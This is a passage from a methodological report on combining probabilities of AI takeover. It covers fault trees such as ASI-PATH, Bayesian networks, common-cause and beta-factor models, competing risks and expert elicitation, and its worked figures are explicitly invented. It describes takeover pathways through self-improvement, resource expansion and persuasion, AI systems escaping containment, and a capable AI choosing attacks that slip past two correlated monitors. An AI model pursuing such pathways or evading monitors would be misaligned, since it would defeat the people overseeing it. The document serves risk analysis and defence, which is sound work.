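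To make a list, the forecaster sorts the 30 takeovers by pathway, counting each one once. If 18 belong under self-improvement, eight under resource expansion and four under persuasion, the list gives 1.8% + 0.8% + 0.4% = 3%. The answers match because both methods count the same 30 futures.

The chain and the list stop matching when one of them leaves something out. Suppose that another 10 takeovers begin with AI systems whose goals were acceptable at deployment but changed afterwards. The chain misses these takeovers if its first condition covers only goals at deployment, while the list would include them under whichever pathway the systems followed. The list's estimate would be too high if the forecaster estimated each pathway by considering only systems that already have bad goals, then forgot that such systems exist in only a fifth of futures.

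People also tend to make opposite mistakes with the two formats. Splitting a chain into more steps usually lowers the total probability, while naming more items on a list usually raises it, as the doctors' estimates showed. If two forecasters are 20 percentage points apart and one used a long chain and the other a long list, each should redo the estimate in the other's format before they look for other reasons for the disagreement.

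### Fault trees and ASI-PATH

A fault tree combines chains and lists in one diagram. The analyst starts with an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety with the first large-scale use of the method to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

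Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Their tree, ASI-PATH, has two branches below the top event, joined by an AND gate. The AI must gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions must be unsafe. Each branch needs three conditions. For the AI to gain the advantage:

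- superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible
- people must build a "seed AI", meaning one able to begin the process
- containment must fail

For its actions to be unsafe:

- human attempts to give it safe goals must fail
- it must not make its own goals safe
- nobody must be able to deter it

These upper layers use only AND gates, so they form a chain of six conditions, like Carlsmith's. OR gates appear lower down. People could build a seed AI by designing something new, by copying a human brain in software, or in some other way. Copying a brain would require scanning it, translating the scan and running a simulation, so an AND gate joins those three steps.

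The choice of gate can matter more than the probabilities. Barrett and Baum were unsure whether safety measures built into the seed AI might be enough by themselves, or might work only together with training during self-improvement. Suppose each kind of measure has an independent 30% chance of failing. If either kind is enough for safety, safety fails only when both do (an AND gate), which has a probability of 9%. If both kinds are needed, one failure is enough (an OR gate), and the probability rises to 51%. Barrett and Baum marked such gates "AND/OR?" and suggested giving a probability to each possibility. If the two are considered equally likely, the overall probability of failure is 30%.

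The same problem can arise from ordinary wording. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence they explain that the AI must take off *and* escape containment. An AND gate fits this explanation better, because both barriers must fail. Anyone who puts numbers into the tree should settle such points first.

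Barrett and Baum put no numbers into the diagram because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. They wanted it to show where people could intervene. For instance, a board that reviews risky research could affect whether anyone builds a seed AI, and confinement could affect whether a superintelligence escapes.

### Extending the tree to every pathway

ASI-PATH can't give a combined probability of takeover because it covers only self-improvement. It includes persuasion only as a way for an AI that is already superintelligent to escape. The tree leaves out, for example, a company's AI system that slowly gains control of an economy without redesigning itself. The tree's top event also differs slightly from takeover. Barrett and Baum assumed in the model that losing control to an AI is not in itself a catastrophe, so the top event occurs only if the AI goes on to cause one.

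A tree for all the pathways needs a new OR gate at the top:

- **AI takeover by the stated date** (any one is enough)
  - **Through self-improvement** (needs all three): AI systems have goals people would reject; they become far more capable by improving themselves; containment fails.
  - **Through resource expansion** (needs all three): AI systems have goals people would reject; they gain great wealth or industrial capacity; nobody can confiscate it.
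  - **Through persuasion** (needs all three): AI systems have goals people would reject; they win over people with enough authority; nobody can overrule those people.
  - **Through any other pathway**, including slow takeovers with no identifiable first step.

The same condition, goals that people would reject, appears in all three named branches, so the calculation has to treat it as a single event. Suppose the goals have a 20% chance of arising and, if they do, each named pathway has an independent 50% chance of succeeding. Each branch then has a probability of 10%. Treating the branches as independent would give a 27% chance that at least one pathway succeeds, which is impossible because none can succeed without the goals, and those have only a 20% chance of arising. Counting the goals once gives 17.5%.

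The tree also helps compare defences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of failures that together cause the top event. In this tree, bad goals, rapid self-improvement and failed containment form one such set. Bad goals belong to the minimal cut sets of all three named pathways, so reliably preventing them would block all three, while better confiscation of stolen money would block only one.

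Fault trees work less well for partial success. An AI system with some wealth might find persuasion easier, but the tree records only whether it gained enough wealth. The forecaster could add "some wealth" as another event, but would have to do the same for every enabling link. Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that the method assumes analysts can identify most of the ways a system might fail before it does. This is reasonable for a reactor with well-understood parts, but much less so for AI systems that operate in almost any setting and make decisions people can't fully explain.

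### Trees that follow events forwards

When the order of events matters, an event tree is often easier to use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it as a map of the possible outcomes of a single initiating event. A scenario tree works the same way but can begin from the present situation. The branches at each fork cover every possibility without overlapping, so the forecaster multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for the paths that end in takeover.

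Suppose there is a 60% chance of a serious warning incident by 2032. If it happens, there is an even chance that governments strengthen their defences. The forecaster then estimates the chance of a later takeover in each case:

| What happens first | Chance of this path | Chance of takeover afterwards | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, stronger defences | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Incident, no stronger defences | 30% | 8% | 2.4% |
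| No incident | 40% | 5% | 2.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.0% |

With these figures, the chance of takeover is 5% on average with or without an incident, but after an incident it depends heavily on what governments do next. Someone who asked only whether warning incidents are good or bad would miss this dependence.

The tree suits pre-emption too, because a branch ends as soon as one system takes over, and slower pathways continue only on the other branches. But trees grow quickly. One with five forks of two branches each can have 32 endings, and one with ten forks can have 1,024. Forecasters usually have to merge similar branches, which may remove the differences they wanted to study.

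### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability conditional on the variables that point to it. Jackson and colleagues credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with formalising the method. It can directly represent common causes and cases where one event enables another. Its drawback is the number of probabilities somebody has to supply.

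A small network for the three pathways might have five variables, each of which is either true or false by the stated date:

- *Race*: competition leads developers to skip important safety tests.
- *Self-improvement*: AI systems with goals people would reject have made themselves far more capable.
- *Resources*: such systems hold assets that people can't easily take back.
- *Persuasion*: such systems have enough human support to block a shutdown.
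- *Takeover*: such systems have irreversible control.

A variable with no arrows pointing to it needs one probability. With one arrow, it needs two, one for when the other variable is true and one for when it is false. Every further arrow doubles the number.

| Variable | Arrows come from | Probabilities to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Nothing | 1 |
| Self-improvement | Race | 2 |
| Resources | Race, self-improvement | 4 |
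| Persuasion | Race, self-improvement, resources | 8 |
| Takeover | Self-improvement, resources, persuasion | 8 |
| Total | | 23 |

Without any assumptions about what affects what, five true-or-false variables would need 31 probabilities, only eight more than the network needs. The network needs fewer because it has no arrow from the race to takeover. Leaving it out means assuming that the race affects takeover only through the other three variables, which could be wrong, since rushed developers might also build worse shutdown systems. Removing the disputed link from resources to persuasion would reduce the total from 23 to 19. Allowing "none", "some" and "a lot" instead of true or false for the first four variables would raise it from 23 to 107.

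Once the network's probabilities are set, evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others, which a list of three separate probabilities doesn't allow. Suppose a race has a 50% chance, and dangerous self-improvement has a 20% chance with a race and 5% without. If investigators discover that such self-improvement has happened, the probability that there was a race rises to 80%. A successful takeover by persuasion may then also look more likely, because the AI systems are more capable and developers have probably been skipping tests.

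If a network's arrows run from real causes to their effects, a forecaster can also use it to estimate how much a defence would help. This requires distinguishing between observing something and changing it. If a government learns that an AI system has a large budget, that is evidence about how the system got it, but a budget the government set itself provides no such evidence. Pearl's methods account for this by ignoring the usual causes of whatever somebody has deliberately changed.

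The arrows can't form a circle, and that is a serious restriction here. This network includes only three of the six links between the pathways, so it can't show money helping an AI system improve itself, for example. Giving each variable a date, as with the loop between an AI adviser's budget and its support, removes the circle but adds work. If the three pathway variables each appear at two dates, and each later variable depends on the race and all three earlier ones, the network needs 63 probabilities. Jackson and colleagues say such additions are feasible but warn that they greatly increase the number of estimates and the uncertainty.

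### What recent risk models cover

Several research groups have begun to build numerical models of AI risk. Jackson and colleagues reviewed these models with help from a workshop of 22 experts. Some of the reviewers had built the methods they were comparing.

One method, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts the reactor engineers' approach. Assessors work through a fixed set of categories covering what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. They trace routes to harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. They then report a range of risk and the assumptions behind it, rather than a single probability. The method is therefore more useful for finding overlooked pathways than for calculating total risk.

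Malcolm Murray and colleagues start from particular scenarios. They estimate how often someone begins an attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows, first without AI and then with it. A companion study applied this to cyberattacks, using two hacking benchmarks to help judge how much AI improves an attacker's chances. The method needs a baseline from past events, which exists for cybercrime but not for AI takeover.

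In earlier work, Jackson and others used Bayesian networks to assess whether the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks passes a threshold for action, such as pausing a deployment. Their networks include defences as well as attacks and, like Murray's models, concern people misusing AI. Neither of these methods has produced a combined probability for the pathways to takeover, though a forecaster could borrow them.

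The review also notes that most current models assume their parameters are independent, a weakness that a takeover model would probably share. An AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Modelling these relationships is laborious, because five parameters have ten pairs that might be related and ten parameters have 45. A complicated model can also seem more accurate than a simple one while depending on more guesses, and workshop participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data were so poor.

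### Which model for which question

A forecaster who needs only the combined likelihood of takeover can start with a short chain that covers all the pathways, then check the result against a list that counts every takeover once. A network is worth the extra work when a decision depends on how one pathway affects another, such as when a funder wants to know whether making persuasion harder would also slow resource expansion.

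| Structure | Works best for | Signs that it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Finding the condition on which two people disagree | Splitting a step lowers the total; plausible takeovers break one of the conditions |
| List | Checking for forgotten pathways | The total rises whenever somebody names another pathway; one takeover fits several items |
| Fault tree | Finding combinations of failures and the defences that block most of them | Nobody can decide between AND and OR; partial success matters |
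| Event or scenario tree | Warning incidents, pre-emption and other questions of order | There are too many endings to judge; the same future appears on two branches |
| Bayesian network | Common causes, enabling links and the effects of new evidence | Most of the figures are guesses; the arrows need to form a circle |

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models, partly because different decisions require different information. One model might give a 3% chance of takeover and another 12%, while in both, preventing dangerous goals reduces that chance more than preventing theft does. That shared result would be enough for a funder choosing between those two defences, but not for a government deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

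## Calculating the combined probability

Suppose a forecaster gives AI takeover within ten years a 10% chance through self-improvement, 6% through resource expansion and 4% through persuasion. All the figures in this example are invented. The example omits the residual category for unlisted pathways, but its probability would enter each calculation in the same way as the other three.

Each figure is the chance that its pathway would end in takeover by the deadline if no other takeover came first. The pathways can overlap under this definition, because in some futures two or three of them would have succeeded. If the forecaster had used the first-step rule, which counts every takeover once, they could add the three figures to get 20%.

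Sienicki and Sienicki write overall risk as a function of separate scores for misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition. They don't specify the function, because doing so would require accounting explicitly for how these risks overlap and depend on each other.

### Bounds that hold under any dependence

The total can't be lower than 10%, because it includes every future in which self-improvement would succeed. It can't be higher than 20%, which it reaches only if no future contains more than one success. For any list of pathways with marginal probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ:

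largest of p₁ … pₙ ≤ chance of at least one ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If the sum is greater than 100%, the upper limit is 100%. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Ferson and Sentz (2017), who work on fault trees, credit George Boole with anticipating them, since he realised what follows from making no assumption about dependence.

The chance that all the pathways would succeed can't exceed the smallest of the three figures, so here it lies between 0% and 4%.

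If the pathways are independent, the forecaster multiplies their chances of failing and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − (0.90 × 0.94 × 0.96) = 18.8%

The chance that all three would succeed is then 0.10 × 0.06 × 0.04 = 0.024%, or about one in 4,200.

The 18.8% total is near the top of its possible range, and the 0.024% chance of three successes is near the bottom of its range. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the total by a factor of at most 1.9, but can understate the chance of three successes by a factor of more than 160. This pattern is typical when the individual probabilities are small. With larger probabilities, such as 50%, 30% and 20%, the total assuming independence is 72%, near the middle of a range from 50% to 100%.

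A forecaster can therefore be somewhat wrong about dependence and still get a useful estimate of the chance of takeover by any pathway, but not of the chance that several safeguards will all fail.

### Adding a common cause

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared flaw in training gives widely used AI systems goals that people would reject. Self-improvement, resource expansion and persuasion can succeed only if the flaw exists. If it does, their probabilities of success are 50%, 30% and 20% respectively, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others.

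The marginal probabilities haven't changed, because 20% × 50% = 10%, 20% × 30% = 6% and 20% × 20% = 4%. But the total is lower:

20% × [1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8)] = 20% × 72% = 14.4%

The chance that all three would succeed rises from 0.024% to 20% × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.6%, which is 25 times as high. The reason for both changes is easier to see in 10,000 imagined futures:

| Pathways that would succeed | Futures if independent | Futures with a common cause |
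|---|---|---|
| None | 8,122 | 8,560 |
| Exactly one | 1,759 | 940 |
| Exactly two | 117 | 440 |
| All three | 2 | 60 |
| At least one | 1,878 | 1,440 |

Because the marginal probabilities are fixed, both columns contain 2,000 successes, apart from rounding (1,000 for self-improvement, 600 for resource expansion and 400 for persuasion). The common cause concentrates these successes in fewer futures. Since people can lose control only once, a second success in the same future does not raise the combined probability.

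The standard formula, inclusion–exclusion, removes this double counting. The forecaster adds the three marginals, subtracts the probability of each pair, and adds back the probability of all three, because subtracting the pairs leaves that case out of the total. The pairs have probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1.2%, so the total is 20% − 6.2% + 0.6% = 14.4%.

Dependence lowers the total only when the marginals stay the same. This doesn't mean that a shared flaw makes takeover less likely. The 10%, 6% and 4% already include the danger from the flaw, and the calculation only changes how the forecaster spreads that danger across futures. A forecaster who had never considered such a flaw and then learned of it would raise all three marginals, and the total would almost certainly rise too.

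This example is also extreme, because takeover is impossible without the flaw. In a milder version, the pathways succeed with probabilities of 30%, 18% and 12% if the flaw exists and 5%, 3% and 2% if it doesn't. The marginal probabilities are again 10%, 6% and 4%, and the flaw still makes each pathway six times as likely, but the total is 17.7%, only about a percentage point below the total for independent pathways. A common cause changes the total substantially only if it explains most of the risk.

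### Beta factors and shared failures

Nuclear engineers have studied common causes of failure for decades, mainly because they need to know how often backup equipment will fail along with the equipment it backs up. Two pumps, for example, may share a design, a maintenance crew or a damp room. Analysts group components with such connections and estimate how often the whole group fails together.

The simplest method is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause disabling the entire group. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time and β is 10%, shared causes disable both 0.1% of the time. Each pump also fails independently 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of the time. Both pumps therefore fail about 0.108% of the time, almost 11 times as often as the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent.

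The model is well suited to AI safeguards. For safeguards like Dung and Mai's, each failing 10% of the time, a β of 10% gives results between full independence and complete overlap:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

Adding safeguards beyond the third barely reduces the chance that all of them fail, because shared failures still happen 1% of the time. Halving β to 5% would reduce it more, to about 0.6% with three safeguards.

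Reactor analysts can estimate β from records of equipment failures, and an AI developer could estimate it for its monitors from test attacks. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 attacks and each of two monitors misses 100. If the misses are independent, both monitors should miss about 10 of the same attacks. With a β of 10%, they should miss about 18. The developer would need many more tests to distinguish these cases confidently. A capable AI system might also choose attacks that defeat both monitors, which random tests would not reveal.

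The method's other weaknesses are that it often treats all the components in a group as identical, and that it assumes a shared cause disables either all of them or none. More elaborate models, which most US reactor assessments use, also allow for causes that disable only some of the group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can also lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure, and it has revised its guidance on which components belong in the same group. Two monitors built on the same AI model probably belong in the same group, but a software monitor and a human auditor may not, unless the auditor relies on the software.

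Applied to the pathways, a beta-style cause would be a single shock that makes all three succeed. If the shock has a probability of 1% and the marginals stay at 10%, 6% and 4%, the chance that all three succeed is about 1% and the total is 17.1%. Both are higher than with the training flaw. The total is higher because the shock puts a few futures into the "all three" row but creates hardly any in which exactly two pathways succeed, so there is less overlap overall. The chance of a triple success is therefore a poor guide to the total.

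### What copulas add and hide

A copula is a function that joins several marginal distributions into a joint one. It lets an analyst set the marginals first, then choose how the variables depend on each other.

The Gaussian copula, the best-known kind, gives each pathway a hidden score that follows a bell curve. A pathway succeeds if its score is above its threshold. The forecaster sets the thresholds so that the scores exceed them 10%, 6% and 4% of the time, and then chooses how strongly the scores are correlated.

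| Correlation between hidden scores | Chance of at least one success | Chance of three successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 4% |

Copulas are convenient because the forecaster can use one number to set the dependence between scenarios anywhere from independence to complete overlap, without having to explain it by flaws or shocks. Copulas also work for quantities that aren't simply true or false, such as how much money an AI system holds or the year in which it escapes.

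This method is convenient, but nobody can observe the hidden scores. The correlation between the scores also differs from the correlation between takeovers. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the scores produces a correlation of only about 0.23 between success through self-improvement and success through resource expansion. An expert who says that the two pathways are "about 50% correlated" could mean either kind of correlation, or something else.

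Choosing a copula also adds assumptions that the forecaster may not have considered. In the training-flaw example, the pairs of pathways had joint probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1.2%. Even if those figures were known exactly, and with them every correlation between the pathways, the probability that all three succeed could be anywhere from 0% to 1.2%, and the probability that at least one succeeds anywhere from 13.8% to 15.0%. A Gaussian copula gives a single value within such a range, based on the shape of the bell curve rather than on any fact about AI.

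For a funder, the most important limitation of a copula is that it doesn't show what causes the dependence between scenarios. The same correlation might come from a shared flaw, from persuasion bringing in money, or from money buying persuasion. A copula is most useful for checking how much the combined probability changes as dependence gets stronger, when the forecaster has no causal model that seems worth defending.

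### Adding an enabling link

Up to now, every total has stayed between 10% and 20%. An enabling link can take it outside that range.

Suppose the forecaster arrived at 6% for resource expansion by imagining AI systems that try to grow rich without having won anybody over. In practice, there may be a 30% chance that AI systems partly succeed at persuasion, for instance by gaining the trust of several large investors and their regulators, and this would raise the chance of takeover through resource expansion to 18%. The marginal probability of that pathway is then an average over both cases:

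(70% × 6%) + (30% × 18%) = 4.2% + 5.4% = 9.6%

Treating the three pathways as independent, but with the new figure, gives:

1 − (0.90 × 0.904 × 0.96) = 21.9%

This is more than the supposed maximum of 20%. The Fréchet bounds are still correct, but they apply to marginal probabilities, and the 6% was the conditional probability of success without any help from persuasion. With the true marginal of 9.6%, the bounds run from 10% to 23.6%.

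Confusing these two kinds of figure is one of the main sources of error in combined estimates. Wrongly assuming independence usually overstates the total, because most suspected common causes make the pathways succeed together. Using figures for pathways in isolation understates the total, and the forecaster may not notice because the answer still falls within bounds that seem guaranteed.

The opposite mistake is to count persuasion's help twice, by raising the forecaster's 6% to 9.6% when the 6% already allowed for all the ways persuasion might help. In that case, the link changes only how the 6% divides between futures with and without partial persuasion. If the ratio stays at three to one, resource expansion has a 3.75% chance without partial persuasion and an 11.25% chance with it, and the weighted average is still 6%. So before adjusting a figure, the forecaster has to find out whether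 its author already allowed for such links.

The 21.9% needs one more correction because it treats full success at persuasion as independent of partial success. It would be more natural to assume that AI systems can take over by persuasion only in the 30% of futures where they have already partly succeeded at it. Resource expansion is also more likely to succeed in those futures, so the two pathways overlap more, which lowers the total to 21.6%. In this example, the link between partial persuasion and resource expansion affects the total mainly by raising the overall probability that resource expansion succeeds, and the added overlap makes little difference.

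A common cause and an enabling link can also operate together. If partial persuasion is equally likely with or without the training flaw, and triples the chance of resource expansion, that chance rises from 30% to 90% in flawed futures that include partial persuasion. It averages 48% across all flawed futures. The total is then:

20% × [1 − (0.5 × 0.52 × 0.8)] = 15.8%

The overlap from the flaw lowers the total more than the help from persuasion raises it, so the total is 15.8%, compared with 18.8% in the original calculation, which assumed independence. Someone who saw only these two totals might conclude that the two forecasters disagreed slightly about the danger, when they hold quite different views of how takeover would happen.

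### Adding time

In these calculations, all the pathways run until the deadline, and the forecaster then checks which ones would have succeeded. In reality, once one AI system has taken over, the other pathways stop.

Statisticians call such events competing risks. A patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer, so whichever happens first rules out the other. Competing risks are usually modeled with cause-specific hazards. A cause-specific hazard is the rate at which a particular event happens at a given moment, among those to whom none of the events has happened yet.

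Let the yearly hazards be 1.0% for self-improvement, 0.6% for resource expansion and 0.4% for persuasion. Hazards for competing events add up, so the total hazard is 2.0% a year. Over ten years it accumulates to 0.2, and the chance that a takeover happens is:

1 − e^(−0.2) = 18.1%

Here e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. The total is below 20% because each year's hazard applies only to the futures that have lasted until then. (If the forecaster treats each year as one 2% draw instead of a continuous process, the total is 18.3%.)

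The chance that a given pathway is the one that actually happens by the deadline is its cumulative incidence. With constant hazards, the pathways share the 18.1% in proportion to their hazards:

| Pathway | Yearly hazard | Chance if it were the only pathway | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 1.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Resource expansion | 0.6% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Persuasion | 0.4% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
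| Total | 2.0% | 19.3% (the sum counts overlaps twice) | 18.1% |

The figures in the last column can be added because only one takeover can come first. The difference between the two right-hand columns is the effect of pre-emption, which is small here but grows as the hazards of competing scenarios rise. If the hazard for self-improvement were 20% a year, the cumulative incidence of resource expansion would fall from 5.4% to 2.5%, even though companies' financial safeguards would be no better.

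Constant hazards are a crude assumption for a technology that changes every few months, but this matters little for the ten-year total, which depends only on the accumulated hazard. A hazard of 1% a year for five years and then 3% a year for another five also accumulates to 0.2 and gives 18.1%. The assumption has a larger effect over shorter periods. By the end of the fifth year, the chance of takeover is 4.9% with the rising hazard and 9.5% with the constant one.

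Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, recommend that medical researchers estimate the cumulative incidence of an event and its competing events over time, rather than use models that assume some patients are permanently immune. This is partly because cumulative incidence avoids unreliable estimates of what would happen after unlimited follow-up. By the same reasoning, it is better to ask whether a pathway will lead to takeover by 2040 than whether it ever will.

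### What data on first events can't reveal

*Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data* explains that researchers can recover cause-specific hazards and cumulative incidence from data on competing risks. Those data alone do not show whether the risks depend on one another.

*A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) considers an animal that could die from several diseases. Each disease has a potential survival time, the age at which it would have killed the animal if nothing else had. Researchers see only the earliest of these ages and which disease caused the death. Tsiatis proves that for any pattern of ages and causes of death, a set of independent diseases would produce exactly that pattern, and so would infinitely many sets of dependent diseases.

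In the invented example, suppose the effects of the training flaw are spread evenly over ten years, and an observer could watch millions of futures and record the first takeover in each. The second column below shows an independent model constructed by Tsiatis's method to match those records in every year. The figures are rounded.

| | Common-cause model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| First takeover is through self-improvement | 7.8% | 7.8% |
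| First takeover is through resource expansion | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| First takeover is through persuasion | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Self-improvement would succeed if alone | 10% | 8.1% |
| Resource expansion would succeed if alone | 6% | 4.3% |
| Persuasion would succeed if alone | 4% | 2.7% |
| Total if somebody closes the self-improvement pathway | 8.8% | 6.8% |

The observer can't use the records to choose between the columns, because both models predict the same observations. Their predictions differ on what happens when somebody removes a pathway, which is what the funder wants to know.

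The error can be much larger. In a simple example from Tsiatis, two diseases have hazards of 0.1 and 0.2 per unit of time when each acts alone, and the strength of their interaction can vary. With the stronger interaction he considered, an animal exposed only to the first disease has a 61% chance of surviving for five units of time, but an analyst with perfect data who assumed independence would calculate 17%. Tsiatis also criticised researchers who treated their model's good fit to the data as support for its assumption of independence, even though a model that assumes independence can always fit.

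Although no AI takeovers have been recorded, the result applies to tests and simulations that researchers stop at the first serious failure. If they stop every simulated economy as soon as an AI system steals money or corrupts an official, they can learn from a thousand runs how often each happens first, but not whether theft and corruption depend on each other.

One solution is to study the interaction directly. Tsiatis quoted another statistician, who asked whether people with heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia than people without it. Similarly, researchers can test whether simulated AI systems that have already stolen money corrupt more officials than ones that haven't, if they let the simulation continue after the theft.

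Another approach is to vary the conditions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) shows that, under certain assumptions, explanatory variables overcome the problem for two common families of models. In the simulations, such a variable might be how well the banks protect their accounts. This helps only if the variables affect the hazards in roughly the way the chosen model assumes, so it replaces an assumption about dependence with one about the form of those effects.

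### What closing one pathway achieves

A safety measure that completely closed the self-improvement pathway would remove a 10% risk. How much it would lower the total depends on the links:

| How the pathways relate | Total before | Total after | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 10% | 6% | 4.0 |
| Common cause | 14.4% | 8.8% | 5.6 |
| Enabling link from persuasion to resources | 21.9% | 13.2% | 8.7 |
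| Independent | 18.8% | 9.8% | 9.0 |
| No overlap | 20% | 10% | 10.0 |

With the training flaw, the remaining risk is 20% × [1 − (0.7 × 0.8)] = 8.8%. Self-improvement would have succeeded in 10% of futures, but in 4.4% of all futures another pathway would have succeeded too, so those futures still end in takeover. Some of this overlap remains even when the pathways are independent, so the risk then falls by slightly less than ten points.

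In this model, cutting the chance of the shared flaw from 20% to 10% halves the total to 7.2%, while closing the largest pathway altogether lowers it only to 8.8%. If the two cost the same, a developer should halve the chance of the flaw first. If the flaw were of the milder kind, closing the self-improvement pathway would be better, since it would lower the total from 17.7% to about 9.5%, while halving the chance of the flaw would lower it only to about 13.7%.

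A pathway with a small chance of leading to takeover by itself can still be worth blocking if it enables another. In the version with the link, persuasion has only a 4% chance of leading to takeover by itself. But a defence that stopped partial persuasion as well as complete success would also bring resource expansion back down from 9.6% to 6%, so the total would fall by 6.5 points, from 21.9% to 15.4%. A defence that prevented only the final step, by making sure that no official could hand over power alone, would leave the investors and regulators as trusting as before, and the total would fall only to 18.6%.

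All these figures assume that AI systems blocked on one pathway don't try harder on the others. But closing the self-improvement pathway might lead them to put more effort into acquiring resources, raising their chance of success there from 30% to 40% if the flaw exists. The remaining risk in the common-cause model would then be 10.4% instead of 8.8%, and closing the pathway would remove four points of risk, less than half of what one might expect from the original 10% estimate.

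## Asking experts for linked probabilities and pooling their answers

A calculation with a common cause or an enabling link needs probabilities that nobody can measure, so the forecaster has to use elicitation, a structured way of asking people for their judgements. The forecaster has to ask about the links between pathways as well as each pathway by itself, and then combine answers from experts who may disagree by more than a factor of 100.

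### Why conditional probabilities are easier to judge than correlations

An expert could describe the dependence between two pathways with a correlation, but some correlations are impossible when the events are rare. If self-improvement has a 10% chance of ending in takeover and persuasion has a 4% chance, the correlation can't be higher than about 0.61, even if persuasion succeeds only where self-improvement would too. An expert who says "0.8" to express a close link has therefore given an impossible answer. The correlation also can't be lower than about −0.07, even if the two pathways never succeed together.

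An expert asked for the chance that self-improvement would succeed, given that persuasion would, can give any answer from 0% to 100%. The question also gives the expert a specific situation to imagine, and the answer can go straight into a Bayesian network.

The expert's answer will reflect everything the condition suggests to them, which may be more than the forecaster intended. For *Conditional Trees*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked people how their estimate of human extinction from AI would change if no AI system were both generally capable and demonstrably aligned by 2070. Experts who were worried about AI multiplied their estimates by 1.5 on average, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, multiplied theirs by 0.8. The superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without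 safe advanced AI was probably a world without any advanced AI. Adding "suppose that advanced AI exists" to the question would have removed the ambiguity.

Observing a condition and intervening to change it need separate questions, as they do in a Bayesian network. A question about observing could begin "Suppose you learn that AI systems hold assets people can't take back," and a question about intervening could begin "Suppose governments make it impossible for AI systems to hold such assets."

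### Wording the questions

To find out how persuasion affects resource expansion, a forecaster could ask each expert four questions, all about the period up to 2050:

1. What is the chance that AI systems with goals people would reject come into wide use?
2. If they do, what is the chance that they partly succeed at persuasion, by winning the trust of several governments?
3. If they have partly succeeded, what is the chance that they would take over through resource expansion, assuming no other takeover came first?
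4. What is that chance if such systems are in wide use but have not partly succeeded at persuasion?

The difference between the last two answers measures the link, so an expert who sees no link will give the same figure for both. Without the phrase "assuming no other takeover came first", some experts will allow for pre-emption and others won't.

Vague terms such as "winning the trust" need thresholds. McCaslin's team wrote a question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems in one country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but they ensure that experts who give different probabilities disagree about the same event.

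Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that experts who give a probability also be asked how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong it is that it won't. The remainder represents the expert's ignorance. One expert might regard the evidence as complete, with 25% of it in favour and 75% against. Another might put the evidence at 0.1% in favour and 0.3% against, and admit to being ignorant about the other 99.6%. Both could reasonably state a probability of 25%, but a policymaker would want to know which of these views an expert held.

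### Errors with "and" and "or"

People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 142 students about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who was outspoken and had cared about discrimination as a student. Of those asked, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

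Professional forecasters made the same error in 1982. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the following year. Another group gave 0.47% to both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. Adding a second requirement can't make an event more likely, but the invasion gave the second group a reason to imagine the break.

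People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. In an experiment reported in 1973, Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most preferred a bet with a 50% chance on a single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. But they preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to the 50% bet.

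An expert who judges a detailed takeover story in one step is therefore likely to overestimate its probability, and one who judges "takeover by any pathway" in one step may underestimate it. Asking for the probabilities of the parts and calculating the combination is safer. But this method risks the multiple-stage fallacy, so the expert should also estimate the total directly.

### Checking that the answers fit together

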